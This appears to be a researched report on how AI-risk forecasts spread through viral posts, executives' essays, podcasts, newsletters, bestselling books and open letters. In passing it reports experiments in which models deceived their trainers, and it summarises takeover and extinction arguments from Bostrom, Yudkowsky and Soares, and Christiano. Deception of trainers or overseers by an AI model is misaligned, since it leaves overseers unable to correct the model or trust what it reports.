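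Other critics wanted evidence of wrongdoing. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of spreading fear without "actual proof and receipts", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing that was not already public. Coxon conceded to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no remedy, although his sixth post had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models.

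The evidence gives little support to the suspicion that Coxon was advertising his employer's product. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of recklessness too.

Senators from both parties responded to Coxon within about two days, but investors seem to have reacted less strongly. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion and raised $81.3 billion (Cirrone and Chu, 2026, *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*). The valuation was below the roughly $2 trillion discussed in September, but too much happened in between to attribute the difference to one resignation. Investors may also find it hard to act on a warning like Coxon's, because no investment pays off after human extinction. Someone who expects AI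 to take customers from software companies, by contrast, can sell those companies' shares.

### What the three posts had in common

All three put the danger within a few years: one to five years for Shumer, 2028 for Citrini and the end of the decade for Coxon. A near date gives readers a reason to act, but it does not guarantee attention. Unicus had predicted trouble even sooner, and few people noticed.

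The posts also read like first-hand accounts. Shumer described his own working week, Coxon described resigning, and Citrini invented a witness who had lived through the crisis. Each post had other sources of authority too. Shumer quoted Amodei, Citrini could rely on its record with investors, and Coxon spoke for colleagues who then came forward.

None of the texts that made their authors famous included a probability. Hubinger did give one, "greater than 10%", and it became one of the most repeated parts of the Coxon story. Probabilities rarely spread widely on their own, but this one concerned the death of everyone, came from an employee of the company involved, and was attached to a post that millions of people were already discussing.

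Falling software shares in February and the Hugging Face break-in before September made all three warnings easier to believe. News outlets also brought the posts to new readers, and hostile articles spread them much as friendly ones did. Fortune alone published Shumer's essay and an attack on it, reported Citadel's reply to Citrini, and ran at least four articles about Coxon in two days.

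## How far do AI company leaders' own visions of the future travel?

On September 6, 2026, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He was far more senior than Coxon, but his essay drew a much smaller reaction, and Forlini gave it one sentence in an article about Coxon.

AI company leaders often publish their visions of the future. The only known readership figure for these texts is modest, but reporters cover them within hours, and some of the phrases and numbers in them later reach legislators and a much larger public.

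### What the leaders predict

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described what could go right once AI surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields. His main prediction was that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He reasoned that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one big discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and guessed that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubted that it could reach a hundred times as often, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He expected to be wrong about many details, but thought a concrete vision would advance the discussion more than a heavily hedged one.

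On June 10, 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "The Gentle Singularity", whose title uses futurists' name for a runaway acceleration of technology. Zeff (2025) described it as a vision of the next 15 years that hypes AGI while playing down its arrival, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*. Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quoted Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started" and objected that he was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine. Seven weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work centrally.

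The tone darkened in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. They might be hostile, terrorists might use them, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put everyone else out of work or destabilize the world by changing it too fast. He thought AI with such abilities could be one or two years away or considerably further, and that humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws and the other modest measures he had supported were not enough.

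In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expected AI to drive more and more of its own development within a few years. He wrote that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling it up at full speed for much longer. He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until they shared safety standards, which he wanted outside auditors or governments to enforce. Within a week, Amodei also called for slower development (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*), and he repeated the call in early December (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*).

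### Modest readership, instant coverage

Ten months after Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put its readership at nearly 600,000 people. No comparable figure has been found for Amodei's essays, Zuckerberg's statement or Pachocki's post. The *AI 2027* website had more than eight times as many users in its first nine months, although Altman runs the company that makes ChatGPT and few people outside the field had heard of Kokotajlo. An author's fame evidently does not guarantee a text the largest audience, though the two sites may count readers differently.

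Dario Amodei's January essay drew coverage the day it came out, though it is about 20,000 words long and takes more than an hour to read. By early afternoon, Frazier (2026) had published an assessment of its policy proposals, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Axios covered the essay the same day in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Fortune ran two articles the next day. In one of them, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than for its warnings.

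Amodei got this attention while arguing for sober discussion of AI's risks. He blamed "sensationalistic" social media accounts for a backlash after 2023 against worries about AI. Altman's essay describes no catastrophe, but *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that people on social media debated it hotly.

Much of the attention to these visions comes from their authors' positions. When the head of a company trying to build superhuman AI writes that it may arrive in two years, the statement describes a plan as well as an opinion, unlike the same forecast from a blogger. Company leaders also know about models that the public has not seen, and Zeff pointed out that Altman's essays often contain hints about what OpenAI is working on next. Investors have reason to read such essays too, because a forecast that AI will soon do most office work implies a huge market for OpenAI's and Anthropic's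 products, and a call to slow down implies that sales will grow later than expected. Interest can also last. Fortune (2026) returned to "The Gentle Singularity" 13 months after it appeared, when Altman said he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence.

### How a phrase reached Congress

Amodei's best-known phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", began in *Machines of Loving Grace* as a summary of six properties of what he calls powerful AI, including the ability to work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. The essay mainly describes how such AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and the practical limits it would face, such as the time it takes to grow cells.

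On June 25, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, used the phrase before a House committee on competition with China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) called it a useful way to think about powerful AI but left out the six properties. He said that such AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei had given a similar date in the essay but added that it might take much longer, a caveat Clark did not repeat. Clark also used the phrase for a different purpose, to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China, more government testing of AI and faster adoption by the intelligence agencies. His written testimony doesn't mention curing disease.

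In January 2026, Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses" in a more alarming way, imagining a security official telling a head of state that such a country was probably the worst national security threat in a century. Fortune (2026) left the imaginary official out of its opening sentence and reported that Amodei was warning policymakers of such a threat, though it kept the word "may". It also remarked that he had not explained which threat from a century ago he meant, mistaking a superlative for a comparison with a specific past threat.

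Clark's testimony is weak evidence that the phrase was popular, because he got it directly from his own boss rather than through a journalist. The leaders' dates also reached Congress through a more independent witness, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had served on OpenAI's board until 2023. In May 2025 she told a House subcommittee that the heads of the leading companies expected AGI within two to five years, and quoted them in a footnote. Amodei thought 2026 or 2027 most likely, Altman expected AGI "during this president's term", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away. Toner allowed that they might be too optimistic, but argued that such AI would transform the economy and international politics even if it came later.

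### How a number reached the headlines

On May 28, 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. According to the article, the warning depended on AI continuing to improve quickly, the government doing little, and employers replacing people en masse once they saw the savings. Amodei spoke up because he thought the country could still avoid the worst outcome.

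Other outlets kept the number and changed what surrounded it:

- Morris (2025), in Fortune that same day, opened with only the upper ends of the ranges, saying that the cuts could come within five years and push unemployment "as high as 20%".
- The Post Millennial's *Anthropic CEO says AI could wipe out HALF of entry-level white-collar jobs* reported that unemployment "will likely spike by 10-20 percent". Amodei had said that it could rise *to* that level. Unemployment was then about 4%, so a rise *by* 10 to 20 percentage points would take it as high as 24%, while a rise by 10% to 20% of its existing level would leave it below 5%.
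- NextShark's *AI could wipe out half of white-collar entry jobs, experts warn* turned one chief executive into several experts and wrote that AI was "poised to" eliminate the jobs. But it did say that unemployment might rise only if the problem went "unaddressed".
- Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* made it sound as if a reporter had forced a secret out of Amodei, who had given the interview in order to warn people.

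The phrase people most associate with the forecast, "white-collar bloodbath", seems to have been the reporters' own. Axios used it in the headline, but none of the article's quotations from Amodei contain it. Two days later, Axios wrote in *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) that Amodei wanted the industry to stop "sugarcoating" this bloodbath, and Fortune was still describing his warnings that way in 2026. The forecast's number probably reached the most people through Matt Shumer's viral essay.

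In January 2026 Amodei complained that some people had missed the range of years and thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers. All four of the outlets above had mentioned a period of up to five years, so careless headlines can't fully explain the misreading. Amodei also blurred the forecast himself by writing in one part of the same essay that AI could "displace" the jobs and in another that it would disrupt them, which a job can survive.

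So far the data show little of what Amodei predicted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, described a July 2026 analysis by Anthropic's Peter McCrory. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen more for workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI, than for other workers. But hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations had weakened. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes the early part of his range look unlikely.

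Amodei's position moved back and forth. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people could do the remaining 10% and accomplish ten times as much. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this as a change of narrative. In June Amodei again warned of lasting job losses.

Forecasts like this can also change the outcome they describe. Axios noted that chief executives were listening to AI leaders, and that some companies had already had to backtrack after replacing people. If a company freezes hiring because it believes Amodei's forecast, it makes that forecast slightly more accurate, whether or not AI can do the work.

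### Does hope travel as far as alarm?

Nobody seems to have compared the audiences of the leaders' hopeful and alarming texts, but Amodei's interview with Axios allows a small comparison. In one sentence he described a future in which doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year, the government balances its budget and a fifth of the population has no job. The headlines were about the jobs. Fear may explain this, but Axios had also presented the interview as a warning, and losing a job would affect most readers more directly than a balanced budget. Similarly, the catchiest phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace* reached Congress without the medical progress it was meant to explain.

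Hopeful texts get noticed, partly because critics attack them. Ars Technica compared Altman's statements to a teenager's first science fiction novel. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* described more favorably a later note in which Altman and Pachocki promised to build AI "to benefit everyone".

An alarming message doesn't guarantee a mass audience either. Much of Pachocki's essay is about technical problems, such as whether researchers can still rely on a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions. Fortune (2026) discussed it after a second OpenAI post, which gave figures on how much research AI agents now do. Coxon's short accusation was much easier to understand. A writer's seniority seems to help a text reach reporters and officials, but a simple, dramatic message seems to matter more for reaching a mass audience.

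### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics suspect that leaders' hopes and warnings are both advertising. A chief executive who says that AI may replace half of all junior office workers is also telling investors how much employers might pay for it. Amodei gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting his company's latest models. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) contrasted the company's "pious claims" about preventing a catastrophe with its trillion-dollar stock market listing. Even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*.

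James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argued more broadly that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and so leave the decision to a small group of technologists. Slashdot summarized his essay in *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* Amodei's interview with Axios fits O'Sullivan's description, since he said that nobody could stop the train, only steer it.

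In 2024, Dario Amodei explained that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. But he has still been accused of hype, even though he talked about the dangers instead.

His defenders can point out that people with less to gain share his fears. Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same concern about jobs. Private remarks bring no publicity, though Axios did not name the executives, and people who confide in reporters may still hope to influence the coverage. Coxon gave up the prospect of Anthropic shares by resigning. Elon Musk was warning about AI in 2014, before he helped found OpenAI.

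Companies also rarely advertise a product by asking the government to restrict it. Pachocki wanted mandatory safety standards, and Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models, which he said was not in his economic interest. But his proposal was also a boast about how much AI could earn. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as Amodei expected. At 3%, raising even $1 trillion would require about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly a year's output of the American economy.

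A more cynical explanation is that large companies welcome costly rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Readers debated this in the comments on computer scientist Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where one replied that the cost of computing already keeps most competitors out. Newport himself doubts that profit explains the companies' behavior at all. He thinks they could abandon their most dangerous projects, AI agents that work unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and lose almost none of their expected revenue. He guesses that many people at these companies sincerely believe they are bringing about a superintelligence that will save the world or destroy it, and he finds that no more reassuring than cynicism.

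The companies' conduct is harder to reconcile with their leaders' warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's doubled pace of development with Amodei's calls for a slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that on the day Pachocki's essay came out, OpenAI announced that its research organization was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

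A company that races ahead may still be sincere in its warnings. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI pursues self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, and a company that fears a less careful rival may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. But a company gives up little by supporting such a rule until someone enforces it. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary, and giving up its lead to do so would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

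The leaders probably believe most of what they write, while self-interest influences what they emphasize. Amodei's September call for a slowdown is hard to explain as a sales pitch, because it came two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when frightening investors could have cost the company the most. Investors bought the shares anyway, which suggests they did not expect the slowdown to happen soon.

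## What part do podcasts and newsletters play?

Podcasts and newsletters give an AI scenario's author much more time with each listener or reader than a headline or a post on X does. A newspaper editor usually cuts an interview to a few quotations and sets them beside other people's views. On a long podcast, the guest can explain a whole argument, and the host decides what to challenge. Many newsletter writers work without an editor.

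Audiences also come to trust a host they have listened to for many hours. According to Podscribe's *Top Podcasts*, an industry ranking, advertisers often consider host-read ads more effective for this reason. That trust has limits. The sports podcaster Bill Simmons dropped ads for ChatGPT because his audience disliked them, according to Podnews' *Bartlett’s crown snatched* (2026). Hosts can also be gentler than reporters. CJR, a journalism magazine, described a 2023 interview in which Elon Musk called his mind a storm and the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how he was doing. Such questions may get a guest to open up, but they don't test whether a forecast is sound.

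### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was in his early twenties, published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness". He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him that April. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains that he assumed the computing power used to train AI would grow about 3.2-fold a year and that better methods would add another 3.2-fold, for a tenfold increase every year. He expected the growth between GPT-4 and 2027 to bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and AGI with it. He also expected the US government to then take over the leading AI companies in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

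Aschenbrenner compared the situation to early 2020, when he saw the pandemic coming but could only "buy masks and short the market". Matt Shumer's viral essay made much the same comparison 20 months later.

Aschenbrenner also talked to Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast for more than four hours, which is longer than most people would need to read the essay's 50,000 words. Journalists provided shorter summaries. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reduced the essay to ten takeaways, though it warned that Aschenbrenner relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

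The interview let Aschenbrenner promote a new hedge fund, and he told Patel that investors might make 100 times their money if markets suddenly took AGI seriously. It also let him argue that OpenAI had really fired him over a memo that criticized its security. The profile in Fortune (2025) included OpenAI's denial next to his account, as news articles normally do.

### Who read it?

Few readers have commented publicly on the essay, and several of them had ties to Aschenbrenner. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I’ve ever read". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who is a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, told Fortune that it expressed what many AI researchers felt. The investor Graham Duncan, who put money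 into the hedge fund and advises it, found the essay provocative. Kannegieter (2024) was more critical, arguing in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in the national security publication Lawfare, that the essay rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

There is much less evidence about Washington. Fortune wrote that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around eagerly, but named none of them. The magazine had granted several sources anonymity, so its reporters may have known more than they printed. Aaronson guessed that "some general or national security person" would read the essay in the future and demand action. No count of the essay's readers seems to be public.

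The hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, but its success doesn't fill this gap because at least two of its first backers knew of Aschenbrenner before the essay. Nat Friedman had reportedly read one of his blog posts in 2023, and Patrick Collison had met him at a dinner in 2021.

Opinions of the essay inside the AI companies were mixed. One governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and presented it well. Some safety researchers thought he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch and encouraged a race with China. A former OpenAI researcher thought that even if the details were wrong, "the timing was perfect". If these insiders are right, the ideas were new only to outsiders, and the essay spread because of its presentation, its timing and its author's connections.

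### How the predictions have held up

Dubach graded the essay against the evidence available by May 2026 and found that most of its technical predictions had come true or were on track. Aschenbrenner had expected AI to improve greatly by thinking for longer before answering, and OpenAI released its first model of this kind within months. He had also expected a shortage of electricity, rather than chips, to hold back American data centers. Dubach noted that a close reader of industry reports could have made most of these predictions too.

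The political predictions did much worse. The leading companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not spent trillions, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this judgment is provisional. AGI by the end of 2027 also remains possible. Dubach thought that Aschenbrenner's optimism about making AI safe had probably held up worst, because later experiments found models deceiving the people who trained them. Aschenbrenner also expected freely downloadable models to fade, but the best Chinese ones are only months behind the American leaders.

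The essay is reputed to have circulated among officials in Washington, but even if it did, they had mostly not followed its advice two years later.

### How large are the audiences?

Specialist channels, which cover AI for people already interested in it, have far smaller audiences than general interview shows. The table compares three specialist channels with two general shows. Patel's figure comes from CreatorDB's *Dwarkeshpatel* (2026), and Import AI's comes from the website of its author, Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who testified to Congress. Transformer (2026), which covers AI policy, gave its own figure in a job advertisement. The general shows' subscriber counts come from Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026), and their audiences per episode come from Podscribe's *July 2026 Podcast Rankings* (2026) and *November 2025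 Podcast Rankings* (2025).

| Channel | Subscribers or readers | Downloads and views per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | 1.4 million on YouTube (September 2026) | not available |
| Import AI | 70,000 weekly readers (undated) | |
| Transformer | over 11,000 (April 2026) | |
| The Diary of a CEO | 22.3 million on YouTube (November 2026) | 4.4 million (July 2026) |
| The Joe Rogan Experience | 21.2 million on YouTube (November 2026) | 3.9 million (November 2025) |

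The last column gives the estimated average number of audio downloads and YouTube views, combined, that an episode receives in its first 60 days. People who downloaded an episode may not have listened to it.

Some well-known channels are missing because they have no comparable public figures. Scott Alexander gave no total in Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), but wrote that paid subscriptions had been falling since 2022 and seemed to be leveling out. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter also had no available subscriber count. Ezra Klein's show ranked tenth on Apple's 2025 chart of American podcasts, according to Media Confidential's *Joe Rogan Lands Top Podcast For 2025* (2025). Ross Douthat's show has no published figure, although his guests have included Vice President Vance.

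A newsletter doesn't need a dramatic message to grow. Sebastian Raschka writes long technical articles about how language models work, and his *200,000 Subscribers* announced an audience about 18 times the size of Transformer's in April. Income doesn't follow audience size either. Podnews' *Fistful of dollars* reported a Forbes estimate that the hosts of TBPN, a technology show, earned $70 million, second only to Rogan, although their YouTube episodes seemed to get about 6,800 views each.

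A small newsletter's ideas can also reach officials who don't subscribe, through its author's speeches. In October 2026 Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change from AI. Clark (2026) published the lecture in *Import AI 477* and explained that such speeches "draw heavily from the newsletter". He described the present as the early stages of the singularity and acknowledged that he was both narrating the development of AI and helping to drive it.

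### Do hosts prefer dramatic guests?

Nobody seems to have published a count of podcast guests by their outlook on AI, so the evidence consists of incentives and examples. Sataua (2026) reported in *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone* that Bartlett expected $60 million in annual revenue. Revenue on that scale gives a show a strong incentive to choose guests who attract large audiences.

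Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, is one of Bartlett's returning guests. According to its description on Rephonic, a podcast database, his episode reveals why AGI has already arrived and why 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027. The jobs forecast looks very unlikely to come true, since American unemployment was still low in mid-2026. But Bartlett doesn't depend on such guests to draw an audience. His October interview with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, passed 7 million views in ten days, according to a press release in Podnews' *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026).

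Patel has given plenty of time to skeptics. A week after the Aschenbrenner interview, he released one with François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that language models would lead to AGI. In November 2026 he hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Another episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), covered criticisms of his own view that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, has also given long interviews. These examples show that skeptics can get long interviews, mostly on specialist shows, but not how often they appear on the shows with the largest audiences.

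A host may also choose alarming guests out of conviction. In an episode description on the podcast site moon.fm, Patel wrote that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He said three months of debates on and off the podcast had changed his mind. Counting guests could not by itself show whether a host wants a bigger audience or has been persuaded by earlier guests.

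The same people also appear on several shows. Kokotajlo has been on those of Patel, Beck, Douthat and Rogan. The sponsor's message in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) advertised an October panel with Kokotajlo, Erdil and two other researchers, a month before the first two debated on the podcast. Someone who follows several shows may hear one person's forecast four times and mistake it for agreement among four experts.

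### Full episodes and clips

Long interviews leave room for the conditions and probabilities that headlines omit. In the November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported both figures and added that the two agreed on more than he had expected. Headlines usually make an argument between a pessimist and a skeptic sound much more polarized than this.

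But even the host's own summary can omit caveats. Later on the same page, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", without giving a probability.

A newsletter's preview text can leave out a forecast's conditions and probability. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) condenses an interview with Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. The post includes his estimate of a one-in-three chance that, "absent any slowing down", superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The preview text that accompanies a shared link mentions only a "meaningful risk" of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months.

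Short clips probably reach more people than full episodes do, although the public figures don't separate the two. The Diary of a CEO's channel released 87 full episodes in the first ten months of 2026 and had 1.03 billion views across all formats, according to the press release in Podnews. At 4.4 million views each, those episodes would account for about 383 million views, or 37% of the total. The true share may be lower, because the 4.4 million includes audio downloads. The remaining views came from clips, older episodes and people who watched new episodes after the first 60 days. The total doesn't include clips that other accounts post on TikTok or X.

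People probably spend more hours on full episodes than on clips. A million complete views of a one-minute clip total about 16,700 hours, the same as about 8,300 people each listening to a two-hour episode. Those listeners are more likely to hear the odds and conditions, while most of the clip's viewers will get a single striking claim.

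## What do bestselling books, famous endorsers and open letters add?

People who fear advanced AI have used books and open letters to spread their warnings since 2014, usually with help from someone more famous than the author. A book has room for a longer argument than even a four-hour podcast, while an open letter shortens the argument to a sentence or two that strangers can sign. Famous supporters have clearly brought these warnings more press coverage, but it is much less clear that they have changed what the public believes.

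### Elon Musk recommends a book

In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much more capable than people would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. In August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." The Christian Science Monitor's article *Elon Musk* reported that users had retweeted or favorited the post thousands of times, and described the warning as harder to dismiss because it came from such a prominent inventor.

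The physicist Stephen Hawking made headlines the same year by warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race", though Physics World's *An artificial threat?* (2016) described the reception as mixed. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book too. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* mentioned all three men but suggested recent striking advances in AI as another reason for the book's success.

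None of the three was an AI researcher, but their fame led critics to argue with them rather than with Bostrom. Many newspaper columnists tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what AI could not yet do, which did not answer Bostrom's argument that people should prepare for machines that might be decades away.

### Two letters in 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter. FLI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. The signatories included Musk and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter was widely publicized, but Silicon Valley did not heed it (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, as O'Brien (2025) pointed out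 in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. This gave an example to people who suspected that the pause was meant to help competitors catch up.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The company heads could sign this one easily because it contained no specific demands.

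*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans surveyed agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who explained their disagreement, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and many others thought other threats were more urgent. But the survey came after the statement, so it can't show whether the famous signatures had persuaded anyone. Many people may have already agreed, or may never have thought about the question before the poll.

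### Launching a book about extinction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in the United States on September 16, 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did technical research for two decades before it turned to warning the public. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals an AI system ends up with, because they grow it through training rather than write it line by line. In their view, a superintelligence would not care about people but would want the resources people need. They say nobody can predict exactly how it would win, just as nobody can predict each move of a chess program that is certain to beat them. They want governments to halt development of large general-purpose AI worldwide.

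MIRI began promoting the book in May. Bestseller lists count advance orders together with first-week sales, so an order placed in June counted as much as a purchase on launch day. MIRI held a question-and-answer session with Soares for people who had ordered early. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* told supporters that buying five or ten copies for friends was fine, but advised against buying copies just to inflate the numbers. According to one supporter, the book had about 5,000 advance orders some weeks before publication.

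The endorsements came partly through personal contacts. A member of MIRI's staff gave the manuscript to many of the people who then praised it, including former national security officials. Even MIRI was surprised when Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book. Actors and musicians added their names, and the list eventually included both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

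An endorsement did not always mean agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but he thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration. Bengio called the book a "thought-provoking scenario". Readers who see such names on a cover may assume that all the endorsers agree with the title, when some only thought the book worth reading.

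MIRI also planned a billboard in San Francisco and posters in the subways of Washington or New York, and offered prizes of $1,000 for designs. In the discussion under *IABIED advertisement design competition*, one entrant proposed an advertisement saying that superintelligence was close. One of the people choosing the advertisements suggested "may be close" instead, because the book takes no strong position on dates. The entrant, who was promoting his own book on the subject, replied that advertisers rarely use words like "may" because they sound weak.

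The organizer's answer drew on the backlash against *AI 2027*, which had included caveats but was attacked anyway. The organizer expected the public to put equal confidence in every claim in an advertisement and to reject the whole story once one part proved false. MIRI was much surer of what superintelligence would do than of when it would arrive, so it preferred to leave out the date.

The title helps with this because it is a conditional claim, and an editor who quotes it has to keep the "if". But it leaves out two other conditions. The book claims that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and anything like the present understanding of AI. Someone who thinks researchers will understand AI much better by the time superintelligence is built can accept the full claim and still reject the title.

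Press coverage began at once. The *New York Times* profiled Yudkowsky, and Soares appeared on Bannon's podcast, according to MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). Interviews with Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the science YouTuber Hank Green followed. The book reached seventh on the *Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover list.

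A book's rank on a bestseller list depends on what else sold that week, and MIRI does not seem to have published a sales total. One reader of *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* noticed that the book had few reviews on Amazon and wondered what its place on the list meant. Another replied that bookstores use the list to decide what to stock. If so, the early orders may have brought the book more display space as well as prestige.

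MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The organization's fundraiser that December raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target, along with all the matching funds on offer.

### The reviews

Reviewers disagreed sharply about whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was right, and somewhat less about whether it was readable. Wikipedia's article on the book collects more than a dozen reviews. The Guardian's nonfiction books editor found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times of London, found the book's claims credible and hoped they were wrong. New Scientist's reviewer also found the book very readable, but thought its argument "fatally flawed" and would rather people worked on problems such as climate change.

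Many hostile reviewers objected to the quality of the evidence. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic*, which had run an excerpt from the book, that the authors were sincere but had made no scientific case. *Reason*'s *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complained that the book's thought experiments rested on unexamined premises. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual.

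Some of the criticism came from publications that take AI risk seriously. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book easier to read than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent". Transformer's *Book Review* said it should have been a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". These reviews are harder to dismiss as prejudice against the subject, and they suggest that the general public was getting a weaker version of the argument than specialists already had.

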